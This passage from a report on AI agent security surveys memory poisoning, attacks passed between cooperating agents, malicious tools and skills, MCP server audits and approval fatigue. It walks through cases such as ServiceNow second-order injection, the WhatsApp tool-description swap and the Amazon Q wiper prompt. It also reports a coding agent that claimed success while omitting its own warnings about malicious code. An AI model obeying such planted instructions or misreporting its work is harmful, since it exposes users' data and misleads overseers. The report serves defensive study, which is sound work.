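### Separate stores, expiry, review and rollback

Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents MINJA from reaching other people, unless the attacker takes over an account. It doesn't prevent a malicious document from poisoning the agent's memory for the user who opens it. Separate memories for different tasks can limit that damage. Yang and colleagues let tasks from different areas share one memory, and in four of the five systems, poison aimed at one area affected tasks in others. With separate memories, though, users may have to repeat the same preference for each task.

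Separate memory files also need protection from other programs. Claude Code already kept a memory file for each project, but the MemoryTrap script could write to all of them.

Expiry limits how long a false entry stays in memory, but it also removes useful facts. In Motwani's tests, the share of requests for which the agent lacked a needed detail rose by one to four percentage points under the enforced rules. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker who can reach the agent at any time can poison its memory again shortly before the victim uses the agent.

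Users can review saved memories, and Rehberger recommends that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving one. These checks work well for an obviously false memory, such as a claim that the user is 102 years old, but less well for a plausible supplier preference among hundreds of entries. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes identifying the responsible entries after something has gone wrong, which may narrow the search but can't prevent the first harm.

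Rollback means removing the poisoned entries or restoring an earlier copy of the memory. Restoring a copy also deletes everything genuine that the agent has saved since. Recording where each item came from allows a more selective repair. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, 67% to 93% of the saved false items stayed in the undefended memories, because nothing linked them to those documents. With origins recorded, none remained. However, the harness assigned origins by session, so a genuine fact from the same session could be deleted too. A full repair also has to cover settings outside the memory. In the MemoryTrap case, restoring only the memory files would have left the changed global setting in place.

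### Which defences have faced adaptive attacks

Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions and markers that told models not to save memories from outside documents, then let the attack program adapt to them. One set of instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% once the attack adapted. The same instructions kept the rate at zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 even after the attack adapted. A prompt can be a useful extra protection, but its effect has to be measured for each model.

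Motwani and Karunanidhi did not use adaptive attacks. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks to each memory system but tested no defences. Motwani and Karunanidhi's enforced rules should hold up better than a filter because they don't depend on an entry's wording. An adaptive attacker would more likely target the person approving the payment, perhaps by sending several emails that appear to confirm the false account number.

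### Why OWASP lists memory sixth

Two reasons support placing memory poisoning below goal hijacking, although the numbering of OWASP's agentic list may not be a ranking. Poisoning usually begins with the same kind of planted text as hijacking, but it then has to succeed at two further stages. Both cases above were also demonstrations by researchers, although Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

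Memory could be ranked higher because one successful attack can affect many later tasks and may be hard to trace. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* makes this argument, but its author co-leads the memory entry and worked on MemoryTrap, so these are not independent evidence. The risk is small for an agent that starts every session afresh and reads only fixed instructions, but a company whose agent pays suppliers from saved details should probably treat memory as one of its main dangers.

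## Agents that act on messages from other agents

When several agents work on a task together, one agent's output goes into another's context window. An agent can therefore receive a stranger's instructions or false information through another agent, without itself reading anything from outside the company.

### Common arrangements

Developers divide work among agents so that each can have its own tools and instructions. Most systems use one of the four arrangements below or a mixture. In the last column, "passing on authority" means letting one agent get something done with another agent's access.

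| Arrangement | Text passed on | Data passed on | Authority passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | Instructions go out, and answers and status reports come back | Files and records that the workers need or find | The orchestrator can set any worker's access in motion |
| Chain | Each agent's answer becomes the next agent's input | The document or record they are working on | A later agent may act because an earlier one approved |
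| Peers | Messages go in any direction, often through a shared board | Shared files and memory | Any agent can ask another to use its access |
| Agents from different organisations | Requests, offers and descriptions of what each agent can do | Whatever each organisation discloses, such as an order | A token or agreement that the other organisation accepts |

An agent's status reports can be as dangerous as its answers. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data, the content agents produce, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next step. If a worker reports that a file is locked and needs a different tool, that report may determine which agent acts next and what access it has.

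### Four ways a message can cause harm

Suppose a company uses three AI agents to book business trips. A search agent reads hotel websites, a booking agent pays with the company card, and an expenses agent records the cost.

An attacker could forge or alter a message between two agents. Someone with access to the network could change the name of the hotel that one agent recommends to another, or resend yesterday's booking request so that the company pays twice. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes research on an "agent-in-the-middle" attack, which changes messages in transit without compromising any agent directly.

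A genuine message can also carry injected instructions. A hotel's web page might say that guests must email their passport numbers to a certain address before booking. The search agent includes this in its summary as a booking requirement, and the booking agent sends the passport numbers. The booking agent never opened the web page, so a rule against acting on untrusted content won't stop it unless the summary is still labelled as untrusted.

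Delegation can give an agent access that it was not granted directly. The search agent has no payment card, but it can ask the booking agent to pay a deposit. If the booking agent accepts any request from a fellow agent, anyone who can influence the search agent can spend the company's money. The booking agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Each further agent that accepts the booking agent's requests gives that person more access.

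An honest error can spread in the same way. The search agent may mistake the price of one night for the price of a week. The booking agent then finds that the trip is within budget and pays, and the expenses agent records the wrong price as the approved one.

Signing and encryption stop only the forged or altered message. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages. A digital signature, made with the search agent's secret key, lets the booking agent detect any change, and a one-time number lets it reject a repeated message. But the search agent itself wrote and signed the passport instruction, the deposit request and the wrong price, so the booking agent would correctly find each signature valid. A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true or whether the sender had the right to make the request.

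### One cascade, step by step

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate tasks and choose tools with little validation.

1. A small flaw in the orchestration leaves some subtasks ambiguous. The agents keep replanning and handing them back and forth.
2. Each round adds tool calls and messages, until the system runs short of resources.
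3. Parts of the system fail. Some agents produce invented answers, and later agents accept them as true.
4. One agent selects a malicious or misconfigured third-party tool.
5. The tool returns harmful instructions, which compromise another agent.
6. The other agents still trust the compromised one, so false information spreads and the agent gains access to sensitive documents.

The first three steps can happen without an attacker. A limit on replanning would have ended the cascade early, and a rule that a failed search must return "no result" would have kept out invented answers. Later, a list of approved tools could have blocked the malicious one, and access checks on the document store could have protected the documents. Signatures would not have helped at any stage, because every message came from its apparent sender. The scenario shows how failures can combine, but it requires several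 of these controls to be missing at once, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### The ServiceNow finding

ServiceNow sells widely used software for managing IT requests and other internal company work, and agents on its Now Assist platform can find one another and ask for help. In 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that attackers could exploit this through "second-order prompt injection", in which an agent with little access reads an attacker's instructions and recruits a more powerful agent to carry them out. According to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), an attacker could copy sensitive company data, change records and gain higher privileges.

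The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on. AppOmni traced the risk to default settings, including one that grouped agents into teams. Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on such software, told The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a bug in the AI. Customers therefore can't rely on a patch and need to check their own settings.

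AppOmni recommends supervising what agents do, disabling settings that let them override that supervision, isolating agents with different duties, and monitoring, which it sells. Isolation prevents a weak agent from recruiting a powerful one, but it also stops an agent that sorts requests from passing a difficult one directly to a specialist.

### What experiments have measured

Triedman and colleagues tested whether malicious content could get multi-agent systems to run harmful code. They used three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and four models from 2024. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page, which led it to download a file. In most configurations, the file imitated an error message saying that the file had to be run as a program. The agent that read the file reported the "error", the orchestrator looked for a way around it, and another agent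 ran the code.

Depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of these trials. Using a fixed order of agents did not prevent the attack, because the sequence still included the agent that could run code. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the malicious code but reported success without mentioning them, and the orchestrator then told it to run the code.

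Older prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of trials on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits a new weakness in how agents coordinate. But it may have succeeded more often because they wrote their attack text for these systems, while the older attacks were fixed templates. They also didn't give the same page to a single agent with the same tools, so the experiment can't show that dividing the work made the attack easier.

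*The Dark Side of LLMs*, as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that models trust other agents too much. Some models that refused a command from a person carried it out when another agent asked. The study reports success rates of 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for attacks that exploit trust between agents. These percentages correspond to 7 and 14 out of 17, so they are probably the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

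Some planted text also instructs the agent reading it to copy it into outgoing messages, so it spreads like a computer worm. Triedman and colleagues describe two early studies. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), self-copying prompts led GPT-4o systems to take harmful actions over 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues tested a worm called Morris II in a simulated company where every email account had an AI assistant. The worm's success depended on the model and on how the assistants searched old mail.

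Two studies suggest that such worms could spread through agent software people already use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that moves between different agent frameworks without human action, by hiding in stored files that agents later load. The worm's success depended on where the framework placed the file in the context window. *AgentWorm* (2026) also demonstrates self-spreading attacks but predicts that they would spread more slowly outside its isolated test. Real agents receive many other messages, which dilute the malicious one, and some owners restrict file changes or require approval before commands run. Platforms may also shorten or filter the message.

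Current models may resist such attacks better than the 2024 models did. GPT-5.5 withstood every fixed attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests, but those attacks differed from those of Triedman and colleagues.

### How far an error can spread

The number of agents an error reaches depends on how they are connected and how well they check each other's messages. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose one agent makes a mistake, every later agent checks what it receives, and each check independently catches the mistake with probability *c*. The chance that the mistake gets past *k* checks in a row is (1 − *c*)ᵏ. In a chain of *n* agents, the average number of later agents that accept it is

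(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … + (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If each agent instead sends its result to three others, an average of 3(1 − *c*) agents accept the mistake in the first round, [3(1 − *c*)]² in the second, and so on.

| Arrangement | No checks | Each check catches 50% | Each check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 5 agents | 4 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 9 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Each agent sends to 3 others, for 4 rounds (121 agents) | 120 | 12.2 | 1.3 |

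In a chain, doubling the number of agents makes little difference to how far a mistake spreads once each check catches half of all mistakes. Branching is more dangerous because if each agent messages three others, a mistake reaches more agents in every round unless the checks catch at least two-thirds of mistakes. The same reasoning applies to worms. If an infected mail assistant writes to 20 others, the number of infections keeps growing as long as more than 5% of the recipients become infected and write to 20 others in turn.

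The table understates how far mistakes spread because it assumes that the checks are independent. If every agent uses the same model, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the first check catches 80% of mistakes and the other 20% get past every check, no matter how many more of the same kind are added. On average, 1.8 agents (instead of 0.25) would then accept the mistake in the chain of ten, and 24 (instead of 1.3) in the branching system.

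### How well existing frameworks cover these threats

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security and governance frameworks in a study for Crew Scaler, a US organisation that submitted the work to NIST. They wrote a long technical description of multi-agent systems and had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats. A specialist in agent systems reviewed the proposals. The comparison used 193 threats in nine categories.

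Each framework received a score for every threat, with 1 meaning minimal guidance, 2 moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of threats with a score of at least 2. OWASP's agentic security guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but it scored 3 on only 14.5% of threats, so most of its coverage is indirect. The lowest coverage was 6.2%, for the US Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which deal mainly with ethics.

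Threats that exploit trust, including trust between agents, had an average score of 1.369 across the frameworks. Of the nine categories, only unpredictable model behaviour and data leakage scored lower. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, scored highest in this category, with an average of 2.09.

According to the study's abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category, but the results contradict this. OWASP covers 65.3% of all threats, so it must cover at least that share of some category. The scores also measure what the documents contain, not whether their advice works, and they weight speculative threats the same as those researchers have demonstrated. So they are more useful for finding missing guidance than for choosing the safest framework.

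*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies gaps in OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems. The guide doesn't cover harm that arises only when individually safe agents work together. It also leaves out confusion between contexts, as when a checking agent reads a shared message board and mixes up messages from agents with different roles.

### Defences and the evidence for them

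The evidence for multi-agent defences is weak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun graded studies from A (peer-reviewed work with formal proofs or materials that others can examine) to D (industry reports). Studies of attacks through tools and document searches mostly earned an A or B, while those of multi-agent defences mostly earned a C, the grade for preprints and similar work by credible researchers. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) found that none of ten agent-security benchmarks measured recovery after a compromise or tested whether a changed plan led to a new permission check. The case for the defences below therefore depends mostly on how they work and on experience with other software.

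In **mutual authentication**, two agents prove their identities to each other before they exchange messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS, an established method that also encrypts the connection. It is a strong defence against impersonation and altered messages, but it protects only individual connections. When a message passes through several agents, the last one needs the original sender's signature to verify who sent it. Someone also has to issue, renew and revoke the keys.

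**Typed messages.** Agents can exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. The search agent might send a hotel number from an approved list, two dates and a price. If ordinary code rejects anything outside the permitted fields, the search agent can't pass on the passport instruction. Status reports need fixed codes too, since Triedman and colleagues' attack relied on a false error message. A form can still contain the wrong price, and it may omit useful details, such as that the hotel's lift is broken.

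Each handoff can limit the next agent to actions that every earlier agent in the chain was also allowed to take. The search agent isn't allowed to spend money, so the booking agent would refuse its request for a deposit. A genuine booking would have to come from the traveller or an orchestrator with permission to spend. This prevents authority from growing as tasks are passed along, but it can be too strict because companies often create specialist agents to do things that other agents can't. The partner agencies also want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

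The order of steps can matter as well. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) points out that existing policy programs can combine permissions this way but can't require proof that an earlier step is complete. It proposes cryptographic proofs, so that the booking agent could refuse to pay until it has proof that a manager approved the trip. This would prevent a compromised agent from inventing the approval, but a manager could still approve the wrong hotel.

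A **circuit breaker** is ordinary code that pauses agents when they pass a limit, such as handing over the same subtask five times or sending 100 messages in a minute. It works well against runaway loops, whatever their cause, and may slow a worm. It won't catch a single wrong payment below the limit, and a low limit may stop legitimate work on a busy day. An attacker could also trigger the breaker to shut down a service. Before restarting the agents, the owner has to remove any false information they have stored, or the same failure may return. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend regular drills that measure how long it takes to contain a failure.

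**Independent checks.** The partner agencies suggest requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk, and also a person when the stakes are high. But if the agents all read the same summary and its price is wrong, they will probably all accept it. A check is more useful if it gets the price directly from the hotel's reservation system, so that ordinary code can compare the two figures. This takes longer and works only when a second source exists.

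Developers can also try to make the agents themselves more resistant to malicious messages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe early tests of "vaccination", which prepares agents to recognise such messages. Vaccination partly limited the spread of the messages but made the agents somewhat worse at their tasks.

### When one agent is safer

Dividing a job among agents improves security only if it separates untrusted text from valuable access. The trip-booking system does this if the search agent can't use the card and can send the booking agent only a completed form. If all three agents run under one account and accept free text from each other, a compromised search agent may be able to do everything the others can. The company would then be better off with a single agent, because it would need only one set of rules and there would be no messages between agents to attack.

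A single agent is also better for a short job with little access, such as summarising a folder of public reports. But merging the three travel agents would give the agent that reads hotel websites access to the company card and passport numbers. Instead, the company could keep the search agent and replace the other two with ordinary programs, since paying an approved hotel and recording the price don't require a language model.

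## Tools, plug-ins and packages from third parties

Most agents depend on tools, skills and software packages written by outsiders. These components, along with the people and services that deliver them, make up the agent's supply chain. Attackers have long exploited the supply chains of ordinary software by slipping harmful code into packages that other programmers use, and agents add two further problems.

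An agent may load components while it runs. Developers of an ordinary program usually choose its packages before release, so they can test the combination they ship. An agent that uses MCP requests a list of tools from each connected server, and that list may change from one day to the next even if nobody has installed anything.

The second is that the model reads descriptions of these components as guidance. A package's documentation doesn't affect how an ordinary program runs, but a tool's description can influence which tools an agent's model calls and what it sends them. A skill consists largely of such text. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill doesn't give an agent any new access, but it lets the skill's author direct an agent that may already have access to files, passwords and a command line.

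*MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, while a malicious skill runs as the agent works on a user's task. If the skill reads a password file during that task, it can look like part of logging in.

### Six routes to an agent

| Route | What the attacker does | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool description | Hides instructions for the model in a tool's description | A tool that appears to do something useful |
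| Change after approval | Offers a harmless tool, then alters it | The tool they approved |
| Lookalike name | Publishes under a name close to a popular one | A familiar name |
| Harmful skill file | Writes instructions or scripts that work against the user | Ordinary documentation |
| Compromised package | Tampers with code that a tool or skill depends on | The same tool, because only the package has changed |
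| Hijacked release | Gets code into a trusted product's official update | A normal update from the usual publisher |

Attackers can combine these routes, for example by giving a harmful skill a lookalike name. A malicious description is especially hard to control because it can take effect before the agent calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) argues that ordinary checks on tool calls therefore come too late.

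### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned about malicious tool descriptions. A week later, in April 2025, the company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a tool could also change after approval. It describes an agent with access to a genuine WhatsApp server and a second server controlled by an attacker.

1. The second server offers a tool that returns a random fact. The user reads its description and approves it.
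2. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description. This one tells the model to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier conversations. The agent's software doesn't tell the user about the change.
3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model follows the new description and calls the genuine WhatsApp tool, which sends the message history to the attacker.

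The attack works through the text that the malicious server gives the model, so the fact tool never has to run, and sandboxing the server would not have helped.

The coding program Cursor asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the confirmation box showed a phone number instead of a contact's name. The visible part of the message was only a greeting, and the stolen conversations were out of sight to the right.

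This was a demonstration and exposed no real users. The researchers also got the agent to leak the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, but this took more work. The researchers suspect that models give tool descriptions more weight than tool results. If so, an attacker who offers a tool has more influence over the agent than one who sends an email.

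The user's protection also depends on where a server runs. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time. If the server runs on the user's own computer, changing them normally requires a package update, which gives the user a chance to inspect the new version, although few people do.

### The tampered Amazon Q release

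In July 2025, an intruder got malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q coding assistant's open-source extension for Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The intruder used the token to add the malicious code to the project, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

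Someone added a prompt to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code that instructed the assistant to delete data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the account of a person who claimed responsibility to the news site 404 Media. This person said they had proposed a change to the project on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. Version 1.84.0 of the extension came out on 17 July.

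Amazon found the faulty token during a security investigation and published its bulletin on 23 July. It cancelled the credentials, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0. The malicious code had reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running.

It's unclear how many people received the code. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that total includes earlier versions and doesn't show how many copies updated to 1.84.0 in the six days before the bulletin.

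### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026, attackers ran a large campaign on ClawHub, a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw agents. Publishing a skill required only a skill file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

The security company Koi (2026) discovered the campaign when researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. They identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from one campaign, and Yomtov checked every finding.

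Most of the campaign's skills were presented as useful products, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. Their instructions required users to first install another program, which was malware. The Mac version could steal passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not open. Another 29 skills had names resembling ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

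The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two contained working code for a betting market, with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer during a normal search. A third posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file, which can contain passwords and keys.

By mid-February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, including fake security scanners. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites Antiy's *ClawHavoc* for a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The totals may differ because some include copies or skills that ClawHub had already removed.

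These are numbers of skills, not of infected computers. Download counts wouldn't show how many computers were infected either, because the attackers inflated them to push their skills up the listings.

In *MalSkillBench*, a later study, 86.3% of 703 malicious ClawHub skills required a fake prerequisite, which suggests that most attackers used the same trick. Security software may recognise the malware that these skills install, but it is less likely to recognise two other skills in the collection, which told the agent that it was an autonomous being meant to expand and used a script to rewrite the agent's prompt.

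### Malicious skills and merely powerful ones

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary more than a hundredfold, partly because researchers count different things. The software security company Snyk (2026) announced 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that number covers skills with any kind of security flaw. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand. The researchers counted copies under different names separately and didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

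Two larger studies used narrower definitions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills that behaved maliciously when researchers ran them, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separated skills that hide an attack from those that openly offer hacking tools. Pandey and colleagues used one language model to read each skill and another to assess what happened when an agent ran it.

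| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, mid-February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious | Under 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with hidden attacks | 0.06% |
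| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 206 judged malicious and 132 suspicious | 5.4% |

The lowest figures are minimums, because nobody could examine every skill closely. The count of 157 came from running only 4,287 skills that had already looked suspicious. Pandey and colleagues' figure may be too high as a measure of attacks, since about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offensive tools, which security testers also use. Their human review of flagged skills was also unfinished. A single campaign can greatly change a marketplace's rate, as one group was behind 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*.

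A skill can be dangerous without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the skills could run shell commands and that 628 had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. They rated the exposure of 1,621 skills as high or critical, yet judged 1,306 of these benign. Reviewers who read a random sample of 140 skills judged benign in full found no missed attacks, so most of the benign verdicts are probably right. But someone who checks only for malice will approve many skills that could do great damage if an attacker misdirected the agent.

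A skill's own list of permissions is little help. Only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable settings had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The list doesn't restrict the skill either. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all other tools available.

Skills can also be compromised through their dependencies, the other software they need. Of the 2,871 skills that named a dependency, 99% didn't specify an exact version for at least one. If an attacker takes over such a package, the next installation may fetch the attacker's code even though the skill itself hasn't changed. Choosing popular skills doesn't reliably avoid threats, since on one of the two marketplaces the most popular group had a slightly higher rate of threats than the least popular.

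### What audits of MCP servers measured

Audits of MCP servers have mostly looked for weaknesses rather than malicious intent. A server that requires no login may belong to an honest company that forgot to protect it. An attacker can still steal its data, or take control of it and send harmful text to every agent that connects.

The widely repeated figure that 41% of 518 MCP servers had no authentication appears to come from *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, a first-person account of a three-month scan. The writer found 214 servers without authentication, but only 156 of them offered tools that anyone could call. Moth's *Someone Scanned Every AI Agent Server in the Official Registry* reports that all 518 came from MCP's official registry. The first-person account says that some came from elsewhere, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of the registry alone.

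In a larger study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost the same percentage. Of the 7,973 servers they confirmed were live, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database in which anyone could search more than 5,000 records.

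A server that requires a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample was not random and included only servers the researchers could test from start to finish, so the result may not hold for every server that uses OAuth.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested more than logins, sending requests to 414 servers and finding 68 vulnerabilities, including ways to run database commands and read files outside the intended folder. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, but these were not necessarily open to everyone. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample lacked OAuth, and many of those required an API key or another token.

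Such audits go out of date quickly. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared by the next round three days later.

Automated scans for malicious code need similar care. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) flagged nearly 8% of the projects as possibly malicious, but warned that careless programmers can produce the same dangerous code as attackers. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes an honest mistake in Amazon's own software, a flaw that could make Amazon Q automatically run commands hidden in a project's settings once a developer had opened and trusted the project. An attacker would still have had to supply the malicious project.

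### One update and six controls

Suppose an office manager's agent uses an outside company's tool to turn documents into PDFs. The tool runs on the manager's computer, and the manager's employer has approved version 2.3. An attacker then breaks into the publisher's release system and issues version 2.4. Its new description contains an instruction for the model to email each document to an outside address, and its new code uploads each document without the model's involvement.

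1. **An approved registry** limits the agent to tools that the company has accepted. It would block a lookalike from an unknown publisher. Version 2.4 has the right name and publisher, so it gets through if the registry approves whole products. If it approves individual versions, 2.4 has to wait for a review.

2. **Pinning by hash** ties the approval to one exact file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and any change to the file produces a different one. The harness has the hash for 2.3, so it rejects an automatic update to 2.4. But if an employee decides to upgrade and records the new hash, the harness will accept the malicious file. Pinning only a version number is weaker, because someone may be able to put a different file under the same number.

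3. **A signed manifest** lists the release's files, their hashes and the tool's description. The publisher's signature exposes changes by anyone else, such as a dishonest download site. Here, the attacker controls the release system, so 2.4 has a valid signature. A signature would probably not have stopped the Amazon Q release either, because the malicious code went through the official process.

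4. **A bill of materials** lists the packages inside the tool. If the attacker's upload code came in a new package, a comparison of the lists for 2.3 and 2.4 would reveal the addition, though not whether it was harmful. If the attacker put the code in the tool's own files, the lists would be identical. The list is more useful when investigators find that a particular package is malicious, because the company can quickly identify the agents that use it.

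5. **Renewed approval** makes the harness compare the new description with the approved one. It finds a difference, disables the tool and shows the change to a reviewer, who would probably notice an instruction to email documents to a stranger. This check would have interrupted the WhatsApp attack. It doesn't catch the upload code, since the attacker could add that without changing the description. Publishers also reword descriptions for innocent reasons, and a reviewer who sees many harmless changes may stop reading them.

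6. **Isolation** gives the tool its own sandbox, with one document and no network connection. The upload fails. But the malicious description still reaches a model that can also use the mail tool, and the model may send the document itself. To prevent that, the company needs to limit the mail tool's recipients or convert documents in a session without mail.

No single control stops both changes in every case. Pinning comes closest, but it fails if someone approves the harmful update, so it depends on careful review. A company without the staff to inspect every release can wait a week or two before upgrading, which gives others time to discover a problem. A two-week delay would have avoided the tampered Amazon Q release. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster review.

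These controls are weaker for remote servers, because the company never receives the code and so can't hash it. The company can check whether a description has changed, but a server may start returning harmful results while keeping the same description. The company then has to rely on limiting what the agent can do with those results.

A skill's signed permission list is useful only if it is accurate and the harness enforces it, and Pandey and colleagues found that skill authors usually provide no list. Until that changes, a company has to inspect the skill's text and scripts and set its own limits.

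### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table summarises the most relevant rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

| Subject | Rule | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the tool list | The list may change over time. Servers that offer change notices should send them to clients that subscribe. | Whether to block a changed tool or ask for approval again |
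| Annotations (labels that describe a tool's behaviour) | Clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. | Which servers to trust |
| Duplicate tool names | Clients should tell them apart, for example with a prefix. | A reliable prefix, since servers can share a name too |
| Confirmation | Clients should ask before sensitive operations and show what the tool will receive. | Which operations are sensitive, and how much of the input to show |
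| Server security | Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. | Checking that a server does so |

The rules for tools don't require signed descriptions, pinned versions or renewed approval after a change. A change notice wouldn't reliably protect users from an attack like the WhatsApp one, because the operator of a malicious server has no reason to send it, so the client has to check the descriptions for changes itself. The new specification makes this somewhat easier by recommending that servers list unchanged tools in the same order each time.

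Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) say in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that servers now also state how long a client can reuse a tool list. This saves repeated requests, but it isn't an approval period. When the time runs out, the client can fetch a new list with different descriptions. The release also strengthens logins. It begins to phase out the registration method in which Zhou and colleagues found flaws on 96.6% of the servers they tested, though that method still works for older software. Authentication remains optional, as Padilla notes, so an owner can't assume a server has it.

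The Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to get the user's consent before running the installation command. This prevents a link from silently starting a program, but the user still has to judge whether the program is safe.

The official registry requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain behind their server's name, but it leaves code scanning to others. The requirement makes direct impersonation harder, though SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* warns that lookalike names remain possible. The registry's maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but the Model Context Protocol moderation policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A company that wants a registry of approved servers therefore has to review the entries itself or pay someone else to do it.

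Even careful reviews of individual servers can miss the lethal trifecta, because three servers may each supply one part of it while working exactly as described. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) therefore call risk a property of the whole session. Before adding a tool, the owner needs to consider what it would make possible alongside the tools the agent already has.

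## Human approval, monitoring and gradual rollout

CaMeL, Motwani's rules for agent memory and checks on changed tool descriptions all pass uncertain cases to a person. They work only if that person reads the request and can judge it. But many agents run with nobody watching, and many others are supervised by someone who approves everything out of habit, which is little safer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, which suggests that people read a plan more closely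 than a single command, though some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper, examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can't tell from the command what the script will do.

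### How approval fails

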